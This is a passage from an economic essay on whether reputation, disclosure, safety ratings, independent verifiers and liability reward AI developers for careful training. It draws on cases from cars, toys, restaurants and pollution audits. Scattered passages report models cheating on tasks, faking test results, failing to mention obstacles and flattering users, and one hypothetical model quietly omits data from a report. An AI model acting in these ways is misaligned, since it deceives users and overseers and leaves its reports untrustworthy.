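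In the model, technology shocks arrive at random at a rate λ. Each one makes the company's current quality obsolete, and the more the company is investing at that moment, the more likely its product is to be good afterwards. The company invests when

c < λΔ(x)

Here c is the cost of investment, x is the company's reputation, and Δ(x) is how much more the company is worth at that reputation with a good product than with a bad one. How hard the company works therefore depends on how Δ changes as its reputation improves, and that depends on the kind of news buyers receive.

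In some industries buyers learn from breakthroughs, which only a good product can produce. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a successful trial in biotechnology and an actor's Oscar. A breakthrough is worth most to a company that buyers doubt, so companies in these industries work hard while their reputation is poor and ease off once it is good.

In other markets, buyers learn from breakdowns, such as exploding computer batteries or a malpractice suit against a doctor. The company with the best reputation then has the most to lose and works hardest to keep it. A company with a bad reputation gets little credit for improving, so it stops trying. Two companies that start out alike can end up with very different reputations because one of them had an accident. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which sellers who received negative feedback became more likely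 to receive more of it and to leave the site.

Buyers learn what AI models can do from breakthroughs, but they learn about safety mostly from failures. In this case, the reputation model predicts that trusted developers will protect their safety record while distrusted ones will stop trying. The cheating rates Gray Swan reported look a little like this split between developers, but they also vary widely among Google's models.

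When public failures are rare, a year without one gives buyers little evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose buyers think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that only careless developers ever have a public failure. If a careless developer has a 50% chance of failing each year, a year without a failure raises buyers' confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 67%. If the chance is 1%, the same year raises it to only 50.3%. A careful developer can therefore go many years without a failure and still gain almost no extra trust.

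The 2013 paper also covers news that suggests a company's quality without proving it. This fits AI better, since careful developers have incidents too. With some forms of such news, and when investing in quality is cheap, companies with low or middling reputations make the effort, but those with the highest reputations ease off. Buyers who are almost sure that a company is good hardly change their minds after one bad report, so the company gains little from avoiding it. If this applies to AI, reputation gives the most trusted developer the least reason to be careful.

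### Short horizons and changing models

Reputation restrains only a company that expects to be around later. Klein and Leffler show that if everybody knows when a company will close, buyers will expect it to cheat in its last period and will then pay only for the minimum quality. That leaves the company nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so it never supplies good quality. An uncertain closing date avoids this problem, but a company that may fail still gives less weight to the future.

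Growth has the opposite effect, because a company with growing sales has more future profit to lose. The table shows the margin needed in the earlier example under different prospects.

| Chance of discovery per period | Steady sales | Sales growing 4% per period | 10% risk of failing per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.11 | $0.02 | $0.34 |
| 10% | $0.53 | $0.12 | $1.70 |
| 1% | $5.26 | $1.21 | $16.96 |

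An AI developer can belong in both of the last two columns, since its sales may be growing quickly while it depends on investors to stay in business. A developer that fears running out of money before it benefits from its caution has reason to act as if it had no long-term reputation to protect.

*A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models this fear with a company that loses revenue and eventually closes if it goes too long without a breakthrough. The company's investment rises for a time after each breakthrough and then falls. In related work, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that a company close to closing has much weaker incentives to invest if it doesn't know the quality of its own product. If it knew an investment had worked, it would stay open, but if it has to learn this from the market, it may close first. Developers are often unsure how safe their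 own models are, so this version seems to fit them better.

Developers also replace models often while keeping the same brand. This makes scandals easier to forgive, since a developer can say that the next version has fixed the fault. Klein and Leffler rule out a fresh start under a new name, but releasing a new model under the old name can also repair some of the damage to a developer's reputation.

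A shared brand could give a company more reason to be careful if customers punished its whole range for one bad model. However, according to *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012), a company can use its reputation in one product to vouch for another only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. AI developers with close rivals in everything they sell don't meet that condition.

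### When one company's failure costs its rivals

Buyers may judge a company partly by its industry. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group's reputation as the sum of its members' reputations. Outsiders see members' individual records imperfectly, so they also judge each member by the group's past behaviour. New members can therefore suffer for what earlier members did, even after those members have gone.

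Collective reputation weakens the reward for care. A careful developer could lose its premium because of another company's scandal, so it gives less weight to future profits, as it would if it were at risk of failing. A careless developer ignores the damage it does to its rivals. Klein and Leffler note that in the extreme case, where buyers can't tell which company made a product, the whole industry bears the cost of bad quality and quality declines. A very large developer has somewhat better incentives, because it bears more of the collective damage itself.

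The best-measured example comes from the car industry. In 2015, Volkswagen was found to have fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions while the test lasted. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied what happened to the other German manufacturers, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. They combined a model of what buyers are willing to pay for different cars with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a group that the event should not have affected.

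The scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German manufacturers' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%. An earlier version of the study found that they gained some of Volkswagen's lost customers, but the damage to their reputation outweighed this gain, and they sold about 105,000 fewer vehicles in the United States, worth $5.2 billion. Part of the fall came from buyers turning away from diesel. Internet searches and the sentiment of Twitter posts supported the view that the rest came from a loss of reputation.

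American toymakers had a similar experience in 2007, when the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products. Many involved paint with too much lead, and almost all the recalled toys came from China, according to *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, compared toy sales across manufacturers and types of toy. Manufacturers with a recall sold fewer toys of the type involved, relative to their other toys. The recalls didn't noticeably hurt sales of their dissimilar toys, but manufacturers that had recalled nothing also lost substantial sales. A 2009 version of the paper found signs of the same industry-wide damage in toy companies' share prices.

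Buyers generalised differently in the two cases. Car buyers appear to have grouped manufacturers by country, while parents worried more about the kind of toy than about the company that made it. If AI customers behave like the parents, a scandal over one developer's companion chatbot would hurt other companies' companion chatbots more than that developer's coding assistant. Neither study shows which grouping AI customers would use. Both also concern faults that a regulator had publicly confirmed, so an ambiguous AI incident might do less damage to the developer and its competitors.

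### Has a reputation for care sold AI?

Anthropic has built much of its brand on caution, so its sales are a good place to look for a reputation premium. Ramp, an American company that supplies corporate cards and expense software, publishes the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer each month. Any payment counts, so a firm that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

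The series below runs from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The figures for May and July come from Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026).

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | about 35% |
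| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | almost 44% | around 40% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Both shares rose by more than six points between April and May, just after OpenAI's had fallen, so the earlier and later figures may not be fully comparable. Ramp's customers also include many technology companies, and Kitson notes that large corporations with other expense systems are missing from the data.

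The figures still clearly show that Anthropic gained a great deal of ground while charging more than OpenAI. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, published after the February figures, describes the two companies' coding tools as roughly comparable, though OpenAI's Codex was cheaper and arguably better on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic won about 70% of the contests between the two among businesses buying AI for the first time, and it had to limit customers' usage because it lacked the computing power to serve them all.

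Customers who pay more for a product that performs no better in tests may well be paying a reputation premium. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, suggests that Anthropic had become "cool", and that choosing a chatbot might be becoming a signal of identity. But a company can charge the same premium because it is fashionable or because customers trust it to train its models carefully, and only in the second case would it lose the premium by cutting corners that nobody sees.

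Model quality explains at least part of the growth. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reports that in March Anthropic led among companies with venture capital funding (66% to 59%) and in software, finance and professional services, while OpenAI still led in every other sector. The first businesses to choose Anthropic were those already using AI most, and many of them were buying a tool for programmers. In October, engineering teams made up 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Programmers may have seen advantages that benchmarks miss, such as code that needs less checking. Restraint in training could have produced some of those advantages, in which case customers were rewarding its visible results.

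Anthropic's gains did not all come from OpenAI losing customers either. Kharazian noted that by January, 16% of Ramp's businesses paid for both, double the share a year earlier.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

A better test would be an event that changed Anthropic's image without changing its models. In early 2026 the company quarrelled with the US Department of Defense over limits on how the armed forces could use its technology. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Shortly afterwards the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. It normally reserves that label for companies from hostile countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026).

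The designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" stripped the company of its military contracts and required defence contractors to stop using its models. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems (Fortune, 2026). *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the administration made the designation formal the following week. A judge then temporarily blocked it.

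Businesses seem to have ignored the government's warning. Ramp's analysts found that Anthropic's growth accelerated in March and concluded that the threat had lost much of its credibility. But the acceleration had started earlier. Anthropic's share rose by 2.8 percentage points in January, 4.9 in February and just over 6 in March. The designation came on the second-to-last day of February, so almost all of that month's growth preceded it, although news of the quarrel may have swayed some buyers before then. OpenAI's share barely changed in March, so businesses don't appear to have boycotted it. The dispute may have brought Anthropic customers on top of its already rapid growth, but we can't tell how many from monthly figures.

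Consumers reacted more visibly. *Anthropic's Rise* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were 295% above their usual rate on one day and that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store. This is weak evidence of lasting demand, because the post gives no number of users, one day of anger is a poor guide to the following month, and some people who downloaded Claude may only have been curious. OpenAI had also begun showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users that February, which gave people another reason to leave.

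The quarrel was about usage rules, not how hard Anthropic trains its models towards a measured target. The company's stance was a search attribute, because anybody could read about it in a newspaper before choosing a chatbot. Customers who rewarded a public refusal might never notice a decision to stop training early, let alone reward it.

The refusal could still have some effect on training if Anthropic's reputation serves as collateral in Klein and Leffler's sense. *Anthropic's Rise* puts the cancelled Pentagon contract at $200 million. If losing it earned Anthropic a reputation for keeping to its principles, the company now has more to lose from being caught breaking them. The reputation works like an expensive shop sign, which has value only while customers trust the owner. But it deters only breaches that customers would find out about.

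Buyers soon began to care about other things. By August OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic. Kitson relays Kharazian's view that developers liked OpenAI's new products, while Anthropic's Fable model suffered from its high cost and strict data storage rules. Anthropic had told users it would keep their data for 30 days. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* had warned in the spring that outages and rising costs could drive customers away, and that switching between the two companies' coding tools cost almost nothing.

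Easy switching makes customers' threat to leave credible, as the theory requires. But it also weakens the threat, because a developer loses little by disappointing customers who would soon leave for a better model anyway. Frequent switching for unrelated reasons therefore has the same effect on the required margin as a high risk of failure.

Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in Ramp's data. Most of these businesses are technology, finance and technical services companies, which are better than most customers at testing a model. The developers' largest customers are therefore a stronger check than the average customer on faults that such tests can catch.

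SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, grew fastest in October, raising its share of Ramp's businesses by 2.2 points to 6.3%. Kharazian called it the fastest-growing software company in the dataset. Its new customers signed up before Gray Swan published Grok 4.7's high cheating rate, so their choice doesn't show they were indifferent to cheating.

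## Safety disclosure, ratings and certification

Buyers who learn about a model's faults only after signing a contract put little pressure on its developer beforehand. Published safety information could reach them sooner, which would raise d, the chance of discovery, in the condition for profitable restraint, g < dR + L. Governments might not have to require publication. Two economists argued in 1981 that sellers reveal their quality voluntarily because buyers assume the worst of any seller that stays silent.

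### Why silence should give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached this result separately. It needs five premises:

1. Each seller knows how good its product is.
2. Disclosing this costs nothing.
3. Buyers can check what a seller discloses, so it can stay silent but can't lie.
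4. Buyers understand the disclosure and will pay more for better quality.
5. Buyers know that a silent seller could have disclosed, and they draw conclusions from its silence.

Suppose five developers sell assistants that informed buyers would value at $10, $30, $50, $70 and $90. If none of them publishes its quality, buyers pay the average, $50. The two best developers can charge more by publishing, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent developer is one of the other three, whose assistants are worth $30 on average. The $50 developer therefore publishes too, which lowers the average to $20, and then the $30 developer publishes. The worst developer gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can infer its quality because it is the only one that hasn't published.

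Economists call this process unravelling. In Akerlof's market, good sellers leave because they can't prove their quality, but here they can prove it, so they stay in the market and leave only the group that doesn't disclose.

When disclosure costs money, the process stops partway. If publishing costs $25, the two best developers still publish, but the other three stay silent and sell at $30. The $50 developer stays silent because publishing would leave it with only $25.

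People also seem to be less suspicious of silence than the argument requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which some players decided whether to reveal a number to others, who then had to guess it. Those who knew the number tended to reveal it when it was favourable and hold it back when it was less so. The guessers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their mistakes.

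### Where the argument fails for AI safety

The premise that fails most clearly is that buyers can check a disclosure. A developer can announce that it stopped training early to keep its model safe, but a customer can't confirm this without the training records. Test results are easier to check in principle, but the developer usually chooses the tests. Erlei and colleagues, whose experiment with AI systems in place of used cars was discussed earlier, point out that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report safety risks. Even if every published number is true, buyers still have to work out which numbers are missing.

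Developers often don't know how safe their own models are. When OpenAI released the HH version of GPT-4o, its launch process included no test for sycophancy, so the company had no score to withhold. If buyers punished bad results more than missing ones, a developer that suspected a problem would be better off not testing for it.

Buyers will pay more to avoid some faults than others. Programmers would probably pay more for a coding assistant with a proven low rate of cheating. But buyers who don't care about harm to third parties won't pay extra for a model that prevents it, even if the proof is perfect. Disclosing a low rate of flattery could backfire, because some customers would prefer a model that agrees with them more often. So voluntary disclosure is most likely to work for faults that buyers already dislike and that someone other than the developer can measure.

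### An experimental market for AI lemons

Erlei and colleagues tested whether labels help buyers when the information is true and simple. They gave 330 people, recruited online, 30 decisions each: ten on whether a skin lesion showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. A correct decision earned about ten US cents.

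Some participants saw only the names of the systems. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. The researchers varied the number of lemons without telling participants how many there were.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high score was a lemon | Extra correct decisions out of ten when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|
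| 3 | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 75% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The scores didn't change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. This improvement almost made up for a doubling of the lemons from three to six. With nine lemons, most of the systems with high scores were lemons, so the scores were little help. Participants in that market still let AI make about a third of their decisions, although even a system with a high score would have been right only about 34% of the time.

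Another 30 people faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which revealed which systems were lemons. They made about three more correct decisions out of ten than people who saw only names. They delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

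This is good evidence that buyers can use an imperfect label. It doesn't show whether labels make developers more careful, because the experiment had no sellers and its prices were fixed. Participants also learned after every decision whether the answer had been right. Buyers get no such feedback on credence attributes, and even with it, participants barely improved their estimates of how many lemons there were.

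### Certification that few buyers understand

*AI as a Credence Good* adds the sellers, in theory. In this model two companies choose between a low-quality AI system and a more reliable one. The reliable system costs more to build and run, and it is slower or less convenient. A company that builds it can buy truthful certification, but only some users understand what the certificate means. On average, users see the reliable system's advantage as

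Δ = λv − ℓ

where v is what the extra reliability is really worth to a user, λ is the share of users who understand the certificate, and ℓ is the cost of the inconvenience, which everybody notices. More certification raises λ, but each further increase costs more than the one before.

Let c be the extra cost of serving one user with the reliable system. The model's profit formulas imply that a company can't gain by being the only one to offer it unless λv is greater than ℓ + c. Suppose v is $20, ℓ is $3 and c is $5. Each user who switched would create $12 of value, but the company gains only if more than 40% of users understand the certificate. If only 10% understand it, the average user sees the reliable system as $1 worse than its rival.

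For some values of the fixed cost of building the reliable system, both companies then offer low quality, although everyone together would be better off if one of them upgraded. The preprint calls this a quality trap. For other parameter values, one or both companies choose high quality. The preprint contains no data, so it can't show which case describes the real market.

Users in the model who don't understand certificates ignore them and never become suspicious of a company that has none, so the model is also not a version of the unravelling argument. The preprint cites a similar result from Fishman and Hagerty (2003), who showed that voluntary disclosure may fail if some customers can't understand it, and that mandatory disclosure can then help.

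For conservative optimisation, ℓ could stand for needless refusals or a less pleasant chatbot. The share λ probably differs greatly between markets. In Ramp's data, a small share of businesses provides most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from firms, and many of those businesses could hire somebody to read a certificate. A developer that sells mainly to them might find careful training profitable even if hardly any of the public understood the certificate. A company with a free chatbot and hundreds of millions of users is much less able to profit from careful training in this way.

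### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

A simpler certificate should reach more people, and the best-known test of this comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing the result of each restaurant's latest hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants before and after the change, using differences in when and on what terms cities within the county adopted the cards. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in the county with those in the rest of California and found a 20% drop. They concluded that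 restaurants had become cleaner, since customers moving to better restaurants couldn't explain the whole drop.

Later evidence does not support the health result. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. Neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

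The evidence that diners responded to the grades is stronger than the evidence that they became safer. Restaurants may have cleaned their kitchens, or just learned what inspectors look for. Inspectors may also have become more generous when a restaurant is one point short of an A.

Diners' response to restaurant hygiene grades depended on features that AI safety ratings mostly lack. Diners saw a single letter at the door when they were choosing where to eat. A public inspector had awarded it, and the restaurant couldn't shop around for another. A dirty kitchen also threatens the person who reads the grade, whereas some of the worst risks from AI threaten other people.

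### What AI developers publish and who rates them

Leading developers publish system cards with their major models. These typically report how often a model complies with harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, and how capable it is in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. More detailed cards also cover deception, cheating and signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. Some disclosures are unflattering, such as Anthropic's report of faked test results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles.

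System cards rarely include what a buyer would need to judge how restrained a developer was in optimising a model, such as the weight it put on user approval, the point at which it stopped training, or the scores of versions it rejected. Meta took the unusual step of publishing a table of three versions trained to different degrees to earn heart reactions from users, but the table appeared in a research paper rather than a system card.

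If unravelling were at work, disclosure should spread from the best developers to all but the worst. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose, found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Some criteria also changed, so part of the fall may be due to stricter questions, but an average of 40 is still far below the near-complete disclosure that unravelling should produce.

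Few organisations rate safety itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks experts to grade developers on their safety practices. In December 2025, they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each and xAI, the maker of Grok, a D. Gray Swan's tracker grades individual models on their behaviour, which is closer to what a customer buys.

No published study seems to have measured whether buyers respond to any of these ratings. Sales figures for the following year don't show an obvious pattern. Anthropic gained many business customers after its C+, but Grok's maker was the fastest-growing AI developer in Ramp's data in October 2026 despite its D. Both changes have plausible explanations unrelated to safety, and most buyers had probably never seen the grades.

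Demand could still come from large customers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who set up a nonprofit institute to promote independent audits, thinks big businesses may insist on an audit before they buy a model (Fortune, 2026). So far there is little sign of this in what businesses buy. A reseller that offers several models could test the idea fairly cheaply by showing safety ratings to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two halves choose.

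### A model tuned for a leaderboard

Ratings that reward the wrong thing can also make developers less careful. On LMArena, an influential public leaderboard, users put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The ranking therefore measures user approval, the same proxy that OpenAI measured with thumbs-up ratings.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation but not released. In the sample battles that LMArena later published, this version's answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

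LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. Its announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the product.

Meta had optimised one version heavily for the leaderboard score and released another. Buyers of the released model didn't get the flattering chattiness that had won the votes, so they were harmed mainly by misleading advertising. A rival could have matched the score honestly only by releasing a model trained just as hard for approval. Leaderboards that rank models by votes therefore threaten conservative optimisation even when nobody games them.

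A developer can inflate its score without any special training by testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before launching Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance moved each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-scoring one would score about 20 points too high on average. Picking the top scorer is again best-of-n selection, with a public ranking in place of the reward model.

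Developers can use the same tactics on safety ratings. A rater can make this harder by buying the model as an ordinary customer would, keeping some tests secret and publishing every result, but each step requires the rater to be willing to annoy the developer.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

A rater paid by developers has less reason to give them bad ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that measured this effect in industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required certain plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

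The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a different audit system. The regulator's programme assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

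The experiment provides strong evidence that the reform worked, but plants in the new system received all its parts together, so the results can't show whether random assignment would have been enough without the repeated measurements or the central fund. The reform depended on a regulator that could act on honest reports, and on a quantity that someone else could remeasure with the same equipment. Verifiers have no comparable equipment for judging whether a developer has done enough to prevent a catastrophe.

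### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Supporters of independent verification in the United States also disagree about who should choose and pay the checker. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would create licensed private verifiers called independent verification organisations. The verification requirement would apply only to developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

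Under the bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), each of these developers would have to retain a verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, simultaneously to the developer and a new official in the Commerce Department. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days. Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

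Supporters argue that AI is an exception among dangerous industries. Fortune (2026) carries a comparison with aircraft makers, drug companies and listed companies, none of which has the final word on whether its own product or accounts are sound. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which discusses an earlier draft of the legislation, compares verification to an independent crash test. Its author, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the verifier model, complains that existing state laws make developers publish safety plans but leave them "grading their own homework". LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises the model, but first sets out the argument that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that private verifiers could update their standards faster than the law can change.

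Access to records matters most for conservative optimisation, because a verifier could use it to confirm restraint that customers can't see. OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A careful developer would want somebody credible to confirm that it is careful.

LawAI objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers, as the plants in Gujarat did. The table compares the Gujarat reform with the bill.

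| | Gujarat reform | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker | Random assignment | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| How the checker earns its fee | Fixed fee from a central fund | The developer retains the verifier, and later regulations would set conflict-of-interest rules |
| Repeat checks | Routine and random | At the official's discretion |
| Reward or penalty for accuracy | Higher pay for accurate readings in year two | Possible loss of licence |

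As a safeguard, the bill would let the official revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) recommends something similar, based on a game-theoretic model. Governments would reward auditors by default and withhold the reward when an auditor missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught.

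How strongly this deters a lenient verifier depends on how much business it could lose either way. If a verifier has four equally profitable clients, and a client will leave after a critical report, honesty costs it a quarter of its profit. Leniency puts all its profit at risk, but is more profitable on average if the chance of losing the licence is below 25%. With 20 clients, the chance would have to be below 5%. Few developers are large enough to need a verifier under the bill, so each client would matter a great deal. The disasters that would expose a lenient report are also rare.

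The courts would add almost no accountability, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct. However, the official would receive all the reports and would almost certainly notice if a developer dismissed its verifier after a critical report.

Some of these weaknesses look easy to repair. The bill separately requires an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. For that audit, it bans payments that depend on the result and any financial interest between auditor and developer. It doesn't repeat these bans for verifiers, but Congress could add them. Congress could also have the official assign verifiers and collect their fees from developers, which would come close to the Gujarat system. LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own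 money on the assessment.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, draws on the experience of accountants to argue that the bill still lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Such records would be especially useful for judging restraint, because without them a developer that stopped training for lack of computing power could tell a verifier a year later that it had stopped for safety.

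Even a perfectly independent verifier would not address many of the faults in this market. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model that flatters a million users or quietly omits a month from a sales report falls outside that definition, so buyers would still have to rely on system cards, voluntary ratings and their own tests.

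## Liability for harm to users and to strangers

A person harmed by an AI model can sue its developer even if they were never a customer. Strangers have no subscription to cancel, so a lawsuit is often their only way to make the developer pay. In the condition for profitable restraint, g < dR + L, the courts determine L, the expected legal cost.

### How a court puts a price on a training decision

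Suppose a developer can stop training a model early, which would cost it $3 million in revenue and cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. Stopping early would prevent $4 million of harm on average. If the developer pays for none of the harm and loses no customers over it, it will keep training. If it always pays in full, it will stop early, because it expects to lose $5 million in damages by continuing and $4 million in revenue and damages by stopping.

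In *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2000) calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Liability that works well makes companies take these precautions and no others. If stopping early cost $4.5 million in the example, the developer would keep training and accept the higher damages.

Courts use two main rules to decide when a company pays damages. Under negligence, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove fault, as De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) explain in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. Both rules lead the developer in the example to stop early, which costs it $3 million. It then owes no damages under negligence, but under strict liability it still pays for any harm from the 1% risk that remains.

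Negligence requires the victim to find out more than strict liability does. To prove negligence in training, a victim might have to show that the developer gave user approval too much weight, or that a reasonable company would have stopped training sooner. Buyers can't observe these choices, and a court can judge them only with the training records and experts to interpret them. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove negligence but must still show that the model caused the harm, which may be the harder of the two when the product is a conversation.

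American product liability law lies between the two rules. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) explains that people call it strict, but a company pays only if its product had a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings. The paper also cites a large literature finding that judging a design is much like judging fault. A victim who challenges a design will often point to a safer one that the company could have sold instead. AI developers train several versions of a model before choosing one, so they may already have built the safer design.

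### Where customers already punish harm

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that lawsuits over widely sold products are expensive and may achieve little if customers would abandon a dangerous product anyway. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales dropped by 90% in 1996 after an E. coli outbreak killed one customer and made sixty others ill. Regulation gives companies another reason to be careful. Studies of cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine found no measurable safety gain from product liability. The two sides in a lawsuit together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

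Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this evidence is thin. Few studies exist, their measures are crude, and two earlier reviews of them reached no firm conclusion. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products, since a plane has to stay in the air both to satisfy the customer and to be safe. They cite a 1983 study, based on interviews with executives of large firms, in which product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did. However, the executives often couldn't tell what the courts wanted them to change.

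Their best point is that buyers learn about a danger gradually, and by the time they react, it may have done much of its damage. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Lawsuits can also start the market reaction that supposedly makes them unnecessary, because they uncover documents and attract reporters and regulators, all of which helps inform customers.

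Polinsky and Shavell seem right about needless refusals. Customers notice the refusals at once and can switch to another developer, so a lawsuit would mostly add legal fees. The same is true of faked code that a programmer catches before it does damage.

The argument is much weaker for flattery. Polinsky and Shavell themselves warn that sales may hardly fall if a harm is infrequent, hard to trace to the product or slow to appear. Harm from flattery can be all three, and flattery also makes the product more attractive. In OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, users preferred and returned most to the version that the company later had to withdraw for flattering them, so market pressure worked against safety. The argument also relies on regulation, but few regulations yet limit how much a chatbot may flatter.

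The argument that market pressure makes liability unnecessary fails for harm to third parties, because customers have no reason to punish a company for harm that happened to somebody else. The case for liability is therefore stronger when the victims are strangers. Polinsky and Shavell give the examples of fishermen whose catch an oil spill has ruined and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. A bank whose systems an AI agent has broken into is in the same position. It may be able to sue the agent's developer, but it can't take its business elsewhere, because it was never a customer.

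### When harm exceeds what a company can pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. If a model causes harm H and the developer has assets A, a court may order it to pay H, but the victims can collect no more than A. They therefore receive the smaller of the two, min(H, A). With ℓ as the chance that a court holds the developer liable, the expected legal cost is

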